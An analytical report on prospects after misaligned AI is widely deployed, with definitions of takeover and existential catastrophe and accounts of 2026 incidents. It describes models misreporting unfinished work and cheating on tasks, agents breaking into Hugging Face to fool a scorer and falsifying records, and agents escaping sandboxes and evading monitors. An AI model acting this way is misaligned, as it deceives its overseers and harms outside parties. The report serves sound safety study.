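# Can the future still go well after obviously misaligned AI is deployed at scale?

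## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A misaligned AI is one whose behaviour goes against what its developers and users intend. Much of the research on AI safety concerns how to avoid building one, or how to catch it before release. The question here is about what happens after both have failed. In a hypothetical case, several thousand firms use a model to write their software, keep their accounts and answer their customers. It reports half-done work as finished, hides errors from the people who check it, and occasionally uses a password without permission. The newspapers have covered all this and the maker admits it. The firms complain but keep paying, because much of their work would stop without the model, and nobody has withdrawn it. How good a future can humanity still have from there, and what does that depend on?

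The scale of this case is hypothetical, but milder forms of the misalignment already exist. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a safety researcher's account of daily work with two of Anthropic's models, reports that the models oversell their work, play down problems, stop early while claiming to have finished and, on very hard tasks, often cheat without making the cheating clear. To Redwood Research, this looks more like a set of habits that were rewarded in training than sabotage or the pursuit of a coherent hostile aim. Some of the six cases that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 go further. They include invented data, files uploaded without the user's consent and attempts to evade oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Cases Involving Deception*. A system that seeks power over people would be at the far end of the same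 range. "Misaligned" covers the whole range because it describes behaviour, so one can apply the word without first settling what goal, if any, the system has.

### From a visible failure to lost control

Misalignment is a *visible failure* when it occurs in deployed systems, informed outsiders can see it, and nobody seriously disputes it. The last condition is harder to meet than it looks, because people can agree on the observed behaviour and still disagree about whether to call it misaligned. When *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader, an AI company employee who sometimes calls current AIs "pretty aligned", objected to the post's mood but disputed none of its specific claims. There is less room for such disagreement when the developer itself admits the misalignment. After its models broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into other organisations'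 systems, OpenAI wrote that the models "took actions that were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

A system is *deployed at scale* when firms, governments or AI developers use it so widely that switching it off would cause large losses. OpenAI faced no such losses when it cancelled the October 2026 release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, because no customer had it yet. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays from the Wall Street Journal that the model "wasn't always honest about telling users of the actions it did or didn't take". Earlier in the year, OpenAI had temporarily taken a misaligned internal model offline to build new safeguards, and the blogger thezvi gave the company credit for this in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*. A model can also be deployed at scale without being released to the public. A laboratory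 that uses an unreleased model for its own research has deployed it, and has deployed it at scale if the research depends on it. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, made the related point that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Taking a model offline and fixing it is a small-scale example of *correction*, which means that humans recognise the failure and repair or replace the systems while they still can. Whether they still can depends on who holds control, and it helps to distinguish three situations.

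In the opening case, humans can still correct the model. Its maker can retrain it, the firms can cancel their contracts, and a government can order it shut down. The obstacles are money, habit and disagreement. Control is contested when an attempt at correction could fail because of what the AI systems do, but people keep enough power that they may still succeed. For instance, copies of the model might be running on machines that its maker does not supervise. Control is lost for good when no human action would restore it. Outsiders cannot always tell from the failure which of these situations they are in. A model that falsifies its reports may be a minor problem that the next update will fix, or it may have falsified the same reports people would use to decide whether to remove it.

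Several overlapping terms describe the loss of control. *AI takeover* is the event in which misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over Earth's civilisation, other than through a trade that they honour. The definition excludes such trades because people might one day hand over power in return for something and receive it, which would be a different event with a different value. *Disempowerment* is broader and means that humans lose the ability to steer their civilisation, suddenly or gradually, whether or not they survive. This could happen without any AI seizing power, if people left one decision after another to systems they no longer understood.

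*Lock-in* is a state in which the main features of the long-term future are fixed and nobody in that future can change them. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the word in nearly this way in *The Precipice* (2020). *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) instead defines it in terms of uncertainty. A feature of the future is locked in at some date if its long-run form was notably uncertain before that date and far fewer possibilities have any real probability afterwards. The reason to prefer this definition is that whether anyone can change a feature depends on whose abilities one counts. An AI built to dislike a certain change might be physically able to make it and still never do so. For this report's question, the two definitions will mostly apply to the same events.

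Under either definition, extinction is one kind of lock-in. Lock-in need not be bad, since people might want to make some basic human rights permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* makes a claim that applies directly to the opening case: if people make no substantial progress on alignment and keep building more numerous and more capable systems, the alternative to a stable human order is probably rule by misaligned AIs rather than business as usual.

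These conditions can occur separately. If humans were disempowered for a century and then recovered, there would have been no lock-in. A human dictator with perfectly obedient AIs could produce a lock-in without an AI takeover.

### Survival, and what counts as an existential catastrophe

None of these terms implies that people die. AIs in full control might leave everyone on Earth fed, healthy and free in their private lives, but make every decision about the future of the planet and of anything beyond it. Whether that outcome is good or bad depends on what the future could otherwise have contained. Philosophers developed the concept of existential catastrophe largely to make such comparisons.

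An existential catastrophe can happen long before extinction. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and the last humans starve. The simplest definition, which equates existential catastrophe with extinction, would count the eruption as the catastrophe, even though most of the damage came when the regime took over.

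Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, had already used a broader definition, in which an existential risk is one where an adverse outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted the outcomes into four kinds. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions, and he included those caused by a badly programmed superintelligence, such as a machine that turns the solar system into a calculator to solve a maths problem. In the other three, somebody survives. In a "crunch", human life continues, but humanity never develops into anything more advanced. In a "shriek", humanity does become more advanced, but achieves only an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation drifts irrevocably towards a state in which the things we value are gone, or survive "to only a minuscule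 degree of what could have been achieved".

In *The Precipice*, Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He does not use "humanity" to mean only *Homo sapiens* or to exclude the value of other animals, and he deliberately leaves open exactly how the set of possible futures determines our potential.

However, potential is awkward to measure because a bad situation may leave a slim chance of escape. Cotton-Barratt and Ord change their example to give humanity such a chance of escaping the regime. Refusing to call this an existential catastrophe because the loss might not be permanent would exclude exactly the sort of event that people should try hardest to prevent. But if we call it one and humanity then escapes, the loss was never permanent. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction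 of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. Under this definition, entering the regime is one catastrophe, and the later closing of the escape route is another, because it removes most of the remaining expected value. Escaping would be an "existential eucatastrophe", their term for an event after which expected value is much higher than before. This definition suits contested control better than the other two because it allows for a loss that is very large but not yet final.

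A fraction needs a whole. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of the available definitions, measures the value of humanity's future as the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly. An event is then a catastrophe if

*expected value before − expected value after > α × (expected value before − expected value given extinction)*

where α is the "large fraction". She suggests 90% and allows that 50% would also be reasonable.

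Suppose humans survive an AI takeover with a small share of future resources. For illustration, let that share be 1%, let value be proportional to resources, and let the other 99% contain nothing of worth. This outcome meets Bostrom's definition because the curtailment is permanent and drastic, even if the survivors are content. It meets Ord's because nearly all of the long-term potential is gone. Under the expected-value definition, the answer depends somewhat on the expected value just before the takeover, even though the final world is the same. If the takeover cuts expected value from 50% of the best feasible future to 1%, the loss is 98%, which meets both the 50% and 90% thresholds. If earlier events had already reduced expected value to 5%, the fall to 1% is a loss of 80%, which meets only the 50% threshold.

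This verdict depends on two assumptions. The first is that value is proportional to resources. If returns diminish steeply, a small share of resources could provide much of what matters, a possibility that needs separate treatment. The second is that the AIs' part of the future is worthless. Greaves points out that, from an impartial point of view, replacing humans with another kind of being need not be a catastrophe if the successors are intelligent and sentient. Even a takeover by AIs that feel nothing might not be a catastrophe if they created many beings whose lives go well. People who care specifically about humans will find this less reassuring.

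Her survey also contains a case that helps with the word "obviously" in the question. In "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship takes over the world and a resistance forms, with reasonable hopes of success. But powerful AI has made the regime permanent, and only its inner core knows. Suppose the resistance finds out. If we measure catastrophe by how far news of an event lowers expectations, the discovery is itself a catastrophe, which seems wrong because it did no harm. Greaves prefers to ask what an event would cause rather than what it is evidence of, and by that test only the takeover is a catastrophe. The same distinction applies to a visible failure of a widely used AI model. News of the failure should lower most people's estimate of how the future will go, but the news does not make the future worse. It may even make the future better, since people can deliberately repair only the faults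 they know about.

### A way of keeping the accounts

None of these authors offers a formula for the question at hand. The one below is home-made bookkeeping. No data lie behind it, and its only use is to stop separate disagreements from running together:

**V = r·G + (1 − r)·S**

V is the expected value of the future, given that obviously misaligned AI is already deployed at scale. The chance that humans correct the systems before lock-in is r. G is the average value of the future if they do, and S is its average value if lock-in under misaligned AI comes first. On this scale, 1 is the best feasible future and 0 is an empty one, which is close to Greaves's extinction benchmark. S can be negative, because a future full of suffering would be worse than an empty one. The scale presupposes that an empty future is a great loss. As she notes, some views in population ethics deny this, and anyone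 who holds one would have to set the zero point differently.

G is less than 1 because people who have repaired their AI systems can still fight a ruinous war or lock in a tyranny, and a late correction may leave lasting damage. S averages over very different worlds: dead machinery on an empty planet, a small human reserve within an AI civilisation, AI successors whose lives are worth living, and mass suffering. The formula omits the case where nobody ever wins the struggle for control. *AGI and Lock-in* gives a reason to set that case aside: if a society has some fixed chance each year of falling into a stable state, it should be expected to end up in one eventually.

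Compared with a world in which correction is certain, the expected loss is G − V = (1 − r)(G − S). People can reduce it by raising the chance of correction, r, or by improving what happens without correction, S. Promising to pay misaligned AIs might raise r if it leads them to confess while humans still hold power, or raise S if it leads them to treat humans decently after humans have lost power.

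The chance of correction is itself a product:

**r = P(people act) × P(repair works, if they act) × P(there is time, if they act and the repair works)**

"People act" means that those with the authority to restrict, withdraw or rebuild the systems do so despite the cost. "Repair works" means that the repaired system behaves as intended and hasn't just become better at hiding the fault. "There is time" means that the repair is complete and in place wherever it matters before lock-in. Because the factors multiply, r can't be higher than the lowest of them, so even an excellent repair technique doesn't help if no one will switch off a profitable model to apply it.

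The factors also affect one another. Acting at the first sign of trouble leaves a society more time, but acting in a panic may lead it to settle for a repair that hides the symptoms. Time also depends partly on how fast developers choose to build more capable systems. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the industry could not responsibly keep scaling at full speed much longer because its unsolved problems were still too serious (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). Slower scaling would leave more time for repair, but it would not by itself make anyone more ready to begin.

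## What visible misalignment looks like today and what it tells us

Most of the misalignment people see in everyday use today is poor work presented as good work. In Redwood Research's April 2026 post on the subject, Ryan Greenblatt describes asking Claude Opus 4.5 to change how a program ran several operations at once. The model wrote the new functions but left the program using the old ones, and it tested nothing. In its summary, it called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested had not changed. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually made the change, the model answered that it had not.

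Greenblatt tried to stop the model from finishing early. He gave it a checklist, a second AI to review the work, and a rule that it could exit only after printing a statement that it had gone through the whole list. The model cited nonexistent time limits, recorded problems as future work instead of fixing them, and sometimes printed the statement when it was false. Its successor, Opus 4.6, less often left large tasks badly incomplete, though Greenblatt attributes most of that improvement to its ability to handle more text at once.

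Opus 4.6 also cheated more. On some very hard tasks, Greenblatt saw it cheat well over half the time, but he isn't sure how far that figure generalises, and he had started setting tasks that invite cheating at about the time he switched models. In one case he had several copies work in parallel on raising a score, then asked another copy to compare and merge their methods. One method was blatant cheating, but the merging model did not flag it, and Greenblatt wasted time refining the result. When he asked about cheating, the model identified the problem at once. AI reviewers helped, but misleading write-ups occasionally fooled even a reviewer told to look for that exact kind of cheating.

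Greenblatt uses these models in an unusual way, often running them unsupervised for long periods on tasks that are hard to check and near the limit of their ability. He expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to meet these problems less often. So we can't infer from his account how often the average customer receives a false report. But it suggests that false reports are most common in work that is hard to check, where a customer is also least likely to notice one.

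Greenblatt calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and traces it mainly to tasks that are hard to grade, where training probably rewarded work that only looked good as well as work that was good. The models usually admit a problem when someone asks directly, which fits his view that they have no hidden plan. He also says he has not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way, although the false checklist statement, which he calls a lie, comes close. He still thinks the problem would eventually be existentially catastrophic if nobody solved it, partly because he expects people to hand safety research over to AIs.

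Readers who replied to the post disagreed less about the facts than about their significance. The AI company employee who objected to its mood argued that people had expected much worse from models this capable, such as strategic power-seeking or deliberate subversion of training and oversight, and that this has not appeared. Greenblatt accepted that the models generally admit mistakes when asked, but was less sure that no model deliberately games its training. Other readers had seen similar behaviour. One reported that several times a week Opus 4.6 broke a program and then claimed that the failing test had already been failing. Another pointed out that people in large organisations also hide mistakes and exaggerate results, and that it may be easier to change an AI's habits than an organisation's. Another asked how a conspiracy of lazy workers who only imitate work could take over anything.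 The reply was that the worry is about far more capable systems, and that today's models already try extremely hard when a task is difficult but its result is easy to check.

Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would be virtually eliminated. Both forecasts are for tasks as hard for the new models as his tasks were for the old ones. He also thought similar misalignment would very likely persist where experts disagree and checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing it.

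About half of that year has passed, and the evidence on later models is mixed. Working only from Anthropic's documents, Greenblatt guessed that Mythos Preview was somewhat better behaved in general, but that the most extreme things it might do were worse. It still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when clearly told not to, much like earlier models. According to one of the readers, Anthropic claimed progress on many of the behaviours in the post when it announced Opus 4.7. However, Greenblatt had found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 considerably more misaligned than Anthropic's descriptions had led him to expect, so a favourable description of the next model is weak evidence.

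### Break-ins during tests

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had attacked real outside targets during tests of their hacking ability.

The largest case began when OpenAI was running several models on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, some of which turned out to be impossible. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up themselves. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

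The agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already worked out how the test generated its answers, but they wrongly inferred that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the answers legitimately. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the company's version made no such check, so breaking into another company did not improve the agents' score.

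Hugging Face was the main victim. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company then had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, but it found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. Hugging Face later reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI adds that the agents copied some private test data into a public dataset and broke into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they had also used other people's accounts on four outside services.

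The agents' recorded reasoning doesn't suggest a plot against humanity. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Others declined, and one described the activity as "clearly unethical". Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, so they may have missed things. Still, the incident partly answers doubts about whether such systems could organise anything. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own tests to gather information for the others.

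OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left them connected.

Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It made four such attacks and recognised in each that the company was real, but never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials stolen from a security company to get further into that company's infrastructure. It had earlier reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be wrong, but then reasoned its way back to treating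 the setting as a simulation. A newer internal model broke into one company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real. These incidents are consistent with improvement from one model to the next, but Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

At the end of July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also taken part in the Hugging Face attack, took the other two. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, agents sent malicious files to real people and planted hidden instructions for AI coding systems, and Mythos 5 behaved in a sustained and possibly deceptive way towards one person.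 The institute had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, so the agents did not need to break out of anything. The institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known harm.

### How close these cases come to a visible failure at scale

All three sets of break-ins occurred in tests. Only the overselling and undisclosed cheating occurred in ordinary use.

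The Hugging Face attack meets two of the conditions for a visible failure, since outsiders can see what happened and OpenAI admits that its models were misaligned. But the main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and the company could deactivate it without taking anything away from customers. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The usual safeguards were also missing. When OpenAI later put models through the same exercises with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the guardrails it uses in production would have flagged the incident as unsafe. These are the company's own findings, and the METR investigation did not cover safeguards. If they are right, we learn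 more from the attack about what the models will do without safeguards than about what customers should expect.

Anthropic's case is less clear because the company considers the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. Its reason is that the models had false information about where they were. That is a reasonable defence of the newest model, which stopped when it learned the truth, but a weaker one of Opus 4.7, which carried on. Outsiders can easily see the AISI runs because a government body found and published them, but those runs also took place in a test with safeguards off.

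Everyday misalignment, by contrast, occurs in products that people use for real work, and some of them would find those products hard to give up. But a customer may need to check the work closely to see the problem, and informed people still disagree about whether to call the models misaligned. Unlike the case at the start of this report, none of these cases involves both a serious, admitted failure and heavy dependence on the system that failed.

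### Damage and evidence

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" because it sees the incident as evidence that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. One of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, agrees it was a major warning shot and adds that it "might be the last one we get".

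Apart from any damage it does, a failure can reveal that the world was already in worse shape than we thought, as the discovery of a secret dictatorship does in Greaves's example. The 2026 incidents did real damage, but it was small on the scale of humanity's future. So if they should change anyone's view of that future, it is mainly because of what they reveal about the world.

An invented example shows how far evidence alone can lower an estimate. Suppose AI systems are either easy or hard to correct, and we don't know which, so we give 60% to "easy" and 40% to "hard". If they are hard to correct, a visible failure is more likely and a good outcome is less likely.

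| AI systems are | Probability before | Chance of a visible failure | Probability after a failure | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy to correct | 60% | 0.3 | 33% | 90% |
| hard to correct | 40% | 0.9 | 67% | 30% |

Before any failure, the overall chance of a good outcome is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 66%. The probability of "easy" together with a failure is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and that of "hard" together with a failure is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. After a failure, the probability of "hard" is therefore 0.36 / 0.54, or two thirds, and the chance of a good outcome falls to ⅓ × 0.9 + ⅔ × 0.3, or 50%.

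The estimate has fallen by 16 percentage points even though the failure caused no harm. The failure only gave us evidence about whether the systems were already easy or hard to correct. If no failure had occurred, the same calculation would have raised the estimate to about 85%.

Now suppose the failure also does damage that lowers the chance of a good outcome by 5 points in either case, bringing the overall chance to 45%. Preventing the damage would have saved only those 5 points. Training the model to stop showing the symptom would not have recovered the other 16 if the systems remained as hard to correct as before. The value V in the previous section already assumes that obviously misaligned AI is in use, so in this example V should start from 50%, not 66%, and only actual damage should be subtracted from it.

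How much the real incidents should change anyone's view depends on how much more likely they were in a "hard" world than in an "easy" one. The table treats them as three times as likely. Somebody who expected agents without safeguards to cheat and break in, regardless of how hard they are to correct, should barely change their view. The AI company employee's reply to Greenblatt uses the same reasoning to argue for an "easy" world. The employee argues that if capable models were hard to correct, we should have seen scheming by now, and that we haven't. The strength of that argument depends on how well we can detect scheming.

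The three disclosures are also not independent evidence. All three came from hacking tests with safeguards off, the same two models appear in more than one of them, and Anthropic looked for its incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one. If they were independent and each favored "hard" by three to one, together they would raise its probability from 40% to about 95%, while a single one would raise it to 67%. They deserve more weight than a single incident, but much less than three unrelated ones.

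### The same failure, hidden

Once a failure has happened, it is more useful to compare seeing it with not seeing it than to keep comparing failure with no failure.

In the example, the failure makes "hard" twice as likely as "easy" whether or not anybody notices it. Suppose that when people notice, they respond well enough to keep the chances of a good outcome at 90% if the problem is easy and 30% if it is hard. When they don't notice, the fault spreads and the chances are 80% and 15%. The overall chance is then 50% if the failure is noticed and about 37% if it isn't. In the second case, people who assumed they would notice any failure would take seeing none as good news and put their chances at 85%. Noticing the failure is bad news compared with what people hoped, but their chances are 13 points higher than if the same failure had stayed hidden.

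Parts of the 2026 incidents stayed hidden for some time. Anthropic's earliest break-in happened in April, but the company didn't find it until late July. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach had noticed nothing. At OpenAI, a team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related incident in early July did not grasp its significance. They had the affected system rebuilt, which wiped the board, and testing resumed. Within days, the agents had built a new board and broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it was not running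 such monitoring on those tests.

The agents also tried to make their behaviour harder to see. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified some record of what they were doing. All the cases the investigators saw were small, and Greenblatt describes them as easily noticed tests. More capable agents might hide their behaviour better, and the failures that outsiders see would then come disproportionately from less capable ones.

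The two situations in Redwood Research's post that are hardest to tell apart are "Easyland", where training has gone well and the AIs are not scheming, and "Lurkville", where they are scheming and nobody has caught them. They can look the same from outside, so the post's forecasts are ambiguous as measures of safety. Companies favour training methods that produce good behaviour in actual use. Greenblatt notes that this can select for models that have lost the bad habits, but also for models that still game their training and behave well elsewhere, as a schemer would. If the overselling has virtually disappeared by April 2027, an outcome he gives a 45% chance, people will still need a way to tell which kind of model they have. He thinks they could be confident of being in Easyland if they knew that the AIs were not yet capable of scheming without getting caught.

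## Whether people stop and change course after a visible failure

Once people can see that a widely used system is misaligned, its future depends on whether those with authority over it act. A *warning shot*, meaning a harmful or alarming AI incident short of permanent loss of control, leads to correction only if several things happen in turn. People have to notice the incident and agree on its cause. Whoever runs the system has to stop it and accept the losses. Rivals have to stop too, or the company that stopped will soon feel pressure to start again. Researchers had argued for years about how far this sequence would get, mostly without real cases, but some occurred in 2026.

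### Where a response can break down

People can get used to warning signs and ignore them even when the facts are public. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recall people arguing around 2010 that the world would surely pay attention if anybody ever saw an AI lie to its makers or try to escape. By August 2025 AIs had done both in tests, and most people had paid little attention. They could always discount the evidence because the behaviour was rare, the setting was contrived, or the model may have been playing a role. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to dismiss each slightly more competent attempt as familiar, until one works. They also don't expect damage to grow in proportion to ability, so an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence (ability far beyond any human's) would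 not first destroy a tenth of the planet.

People might draw the wrong lesson even from a disaster too large to ignore. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any disaster humans can learn from will almost certainly come from a fairly weak AI, because a hostile superintelligence would leave nobody able to respond. People can then blame something other than misalignment and conclude that they need more capable AI. If a terrorist used an AI to make a bioweapon, for example, AI companies might reply that the problem was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build one that can defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had to trick the model into helping, the companies might reply that a smarter model would have recognized the trick.

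This example involves misuse, so blaming the people who misused the AI would be at least half right. That is harder when an AI acts against everybody's wishes, but people can still blame something other than the AI. When Anthropic's models broke into three organisations, for example, the company mostly blamed a badly configured test.

People also can't agree on the cause of a failure if nobody can find it. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to a damaged wire near a leaking coolant line, and worked out how the pure oxygen in the cabin had made the fire worse. NASA later sent seven crews to land on the Moon, and six of them did. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies can't trace a failure this way, so they retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare.

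People may not change course after a disaster even when it has a plausible cause and an easy remedy. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the COVID-19 pandemic. Experts never ruled out a laboratory leak, and few scientists do the research that makes viruses more dangerous, so governments could have banned it with little disruption. Yet in August 2025 it was continuing largely unhindered around the world. They also describe a disaster that did prompt drastic action. After the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. Yudkowsky and Soares think a minor AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government had prepared for it, but they consider it foolish to wait for one.

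The cost of stopping is usually much higher than in the virus case. A home-made model shows how a company could understand the danger and still carry on. Let *p* be the chance that carrying on leads to a disaster, *H* the total harm of that disaster, *s* the share of the harm that falls on the company, and *C* what the company loses by stopping. A company that considers only its own interest stops if

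**p × s × H > C**

As an invented example, suppose that carrying on has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and that the company would bear 5% of that harm. Its expected loss from carrying on is then $500 million. It would give up two weeks of research at a cost of $300 million, but it wouldn't withdraw its main product for three months at a cost of $4 billion. If the withdrawal cost customers another $4 billion, the total cost would be $8 billion. That is less than society's expected loss of $10 billion from carrying on, so the withdrawal would be worthwhile, but the company would still refuse. Liability law can raise the company's share of the harm, and regulators can take the decision away from the company. But withdrawal becomes more expensive for the company as more customers come to depend on the product.

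Rivals complicate the decision to stop, even for a company that cares about everybody. A LessWrong reader illustrated this with numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If a company thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it moves quickly, but only 60% if somebody else does, then stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome. A joint stop might give a better chance than either. However, every company that considers itself the careful one can reason this way, so each has grounds to continue until it sees the others stop.

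In Holden Karnofsky's scenario *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, published on his blog Cold Takes, people respond at every stage and still lose control. AIs that answer customers' questions give false or offensive answers. Their makers train them against it, the problem becomes rare, and some people conclude that the market takes care of safety. Later AIs fake research data and steal money through security holes, and their makers train them against that too. Incidents become rare again, but this time the training has taught the AIs to avoid getting caught.

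One insider points to a chart showing a steep drop in incidents. A colleague suggests that the AIs may just be getting more patient, and proposes slower scaling, lobbying for regulation, better security and a bigger safety budget. The reply to each proposal is that competitors would get ahead. By the time AIs inside a bank help other AIs rob it, people around the world are demanding a halt. But before anyone has diagnosed an incident, developers have built much better AIs than the one that caused it, and more of the economy depends on AI.

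Karnofsky is describing what could happen if people prepare little, and he doesn't think his case for worry is close to conclusive. The story also requires a long run of failures. Robbed banks complain, courts award damages, and one might expect so much public alarm to lead somebody to insist on independent checks. Still, the story shows that a company can respond to every incident without ever correcting the system. So to judge a response, we have to look at what the company changed and who decided that the change was enough.

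### Two accounts in which people change course

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith is more hopeful about correction in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* One step in his argument is that misaligned AIs seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage. If that and the earlier steps happened, he gave a 40% chance that the problem would grow until it permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity. So he thought people would probably keep or regain control even after damage on that scale.

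Carlsmith is optimistic partly because he expects people to learn from early failures. Weaker systems will probably misbehave first, when they can do only limited harm. People who have seen this will be slower to deploy the next system and will spend more on making it safe. Humans also start with nearly all the power, and an AI that gains some of it must still compete for the rest. But he worries that capabilities might rise too fast for people to learn from earlier failures, that a fix might work only on the failures already seen, and that a few incautious developers could undo everyone else's restraint.

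Carlsmith's 60% chance of correction roughly matches *r* in this report's formula, although he assumes much greater damage than any so far. Since *r* is the product of three chances, it can only reach 60% if each of them, including the chance that people act, is at least 60%. That is a demanding standard, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate of the risk.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes such a response in more detail. Researchers at a fictional American company, OpenBrain, find strong but inconclusive evidence that their newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned, and a whistleblower leaks the evidence to the press. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using the model while a Chinese rival is about two months behind. In one branch, they continue with quick fixes, the warning signs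 disappear, and AI eventually kills almost everyone.

In the slowdown branch, the committee restricts Agent-4. Its copies can now exchange only messages that humans can read, and a safety team expanded with outside researchers catches it lying. OpenBrain shuts it down, goes back to older and weaker models, and builds successors whose reasoning people can follow. The American government gives OpenBrain most of its domestic competitors' computing power, which helps the company keep its lead over China while it slows down.

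The committee has the same evidence in both branches of AI 2027, so the outcome depends on how a few people vote. The slowdown also requires a leak, a body with the authority to stop the model, and a government willing to deal with the rivals. Agent-4 works only inside OpenBrain, so shutting it down slows the company's research but doesn't take away a system that a hospital or bank depends on. The slowdown branch was written after the other one, to show a more hopeful way the story could end.

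### What the companies stopped in 2026, and for how long

Soon after OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored limited use fairly quickly. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success, on its latest models intended for release. It gave as reasons the attack and the possibility that its coming model Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of hacking ability in its own safety rules. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

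Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 3 September, about six weeks after tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, it began to release GPT-6 Astra. By then it had classed the model as its first Critical one, and it restricted access to the model's full hacking abilities. Meanwhile, it was rewriting its safety rules because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The planned changes add safeguards, but OpenAI is now deciding under pressure what it had meant to settle in advance.

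The next pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It covered training and much of the internal use of OpenAI's most capable models and lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had found and reported that the agents could not easily have escaped without its monitors detecting them. It restarted training on 1 October with internet access blocked.

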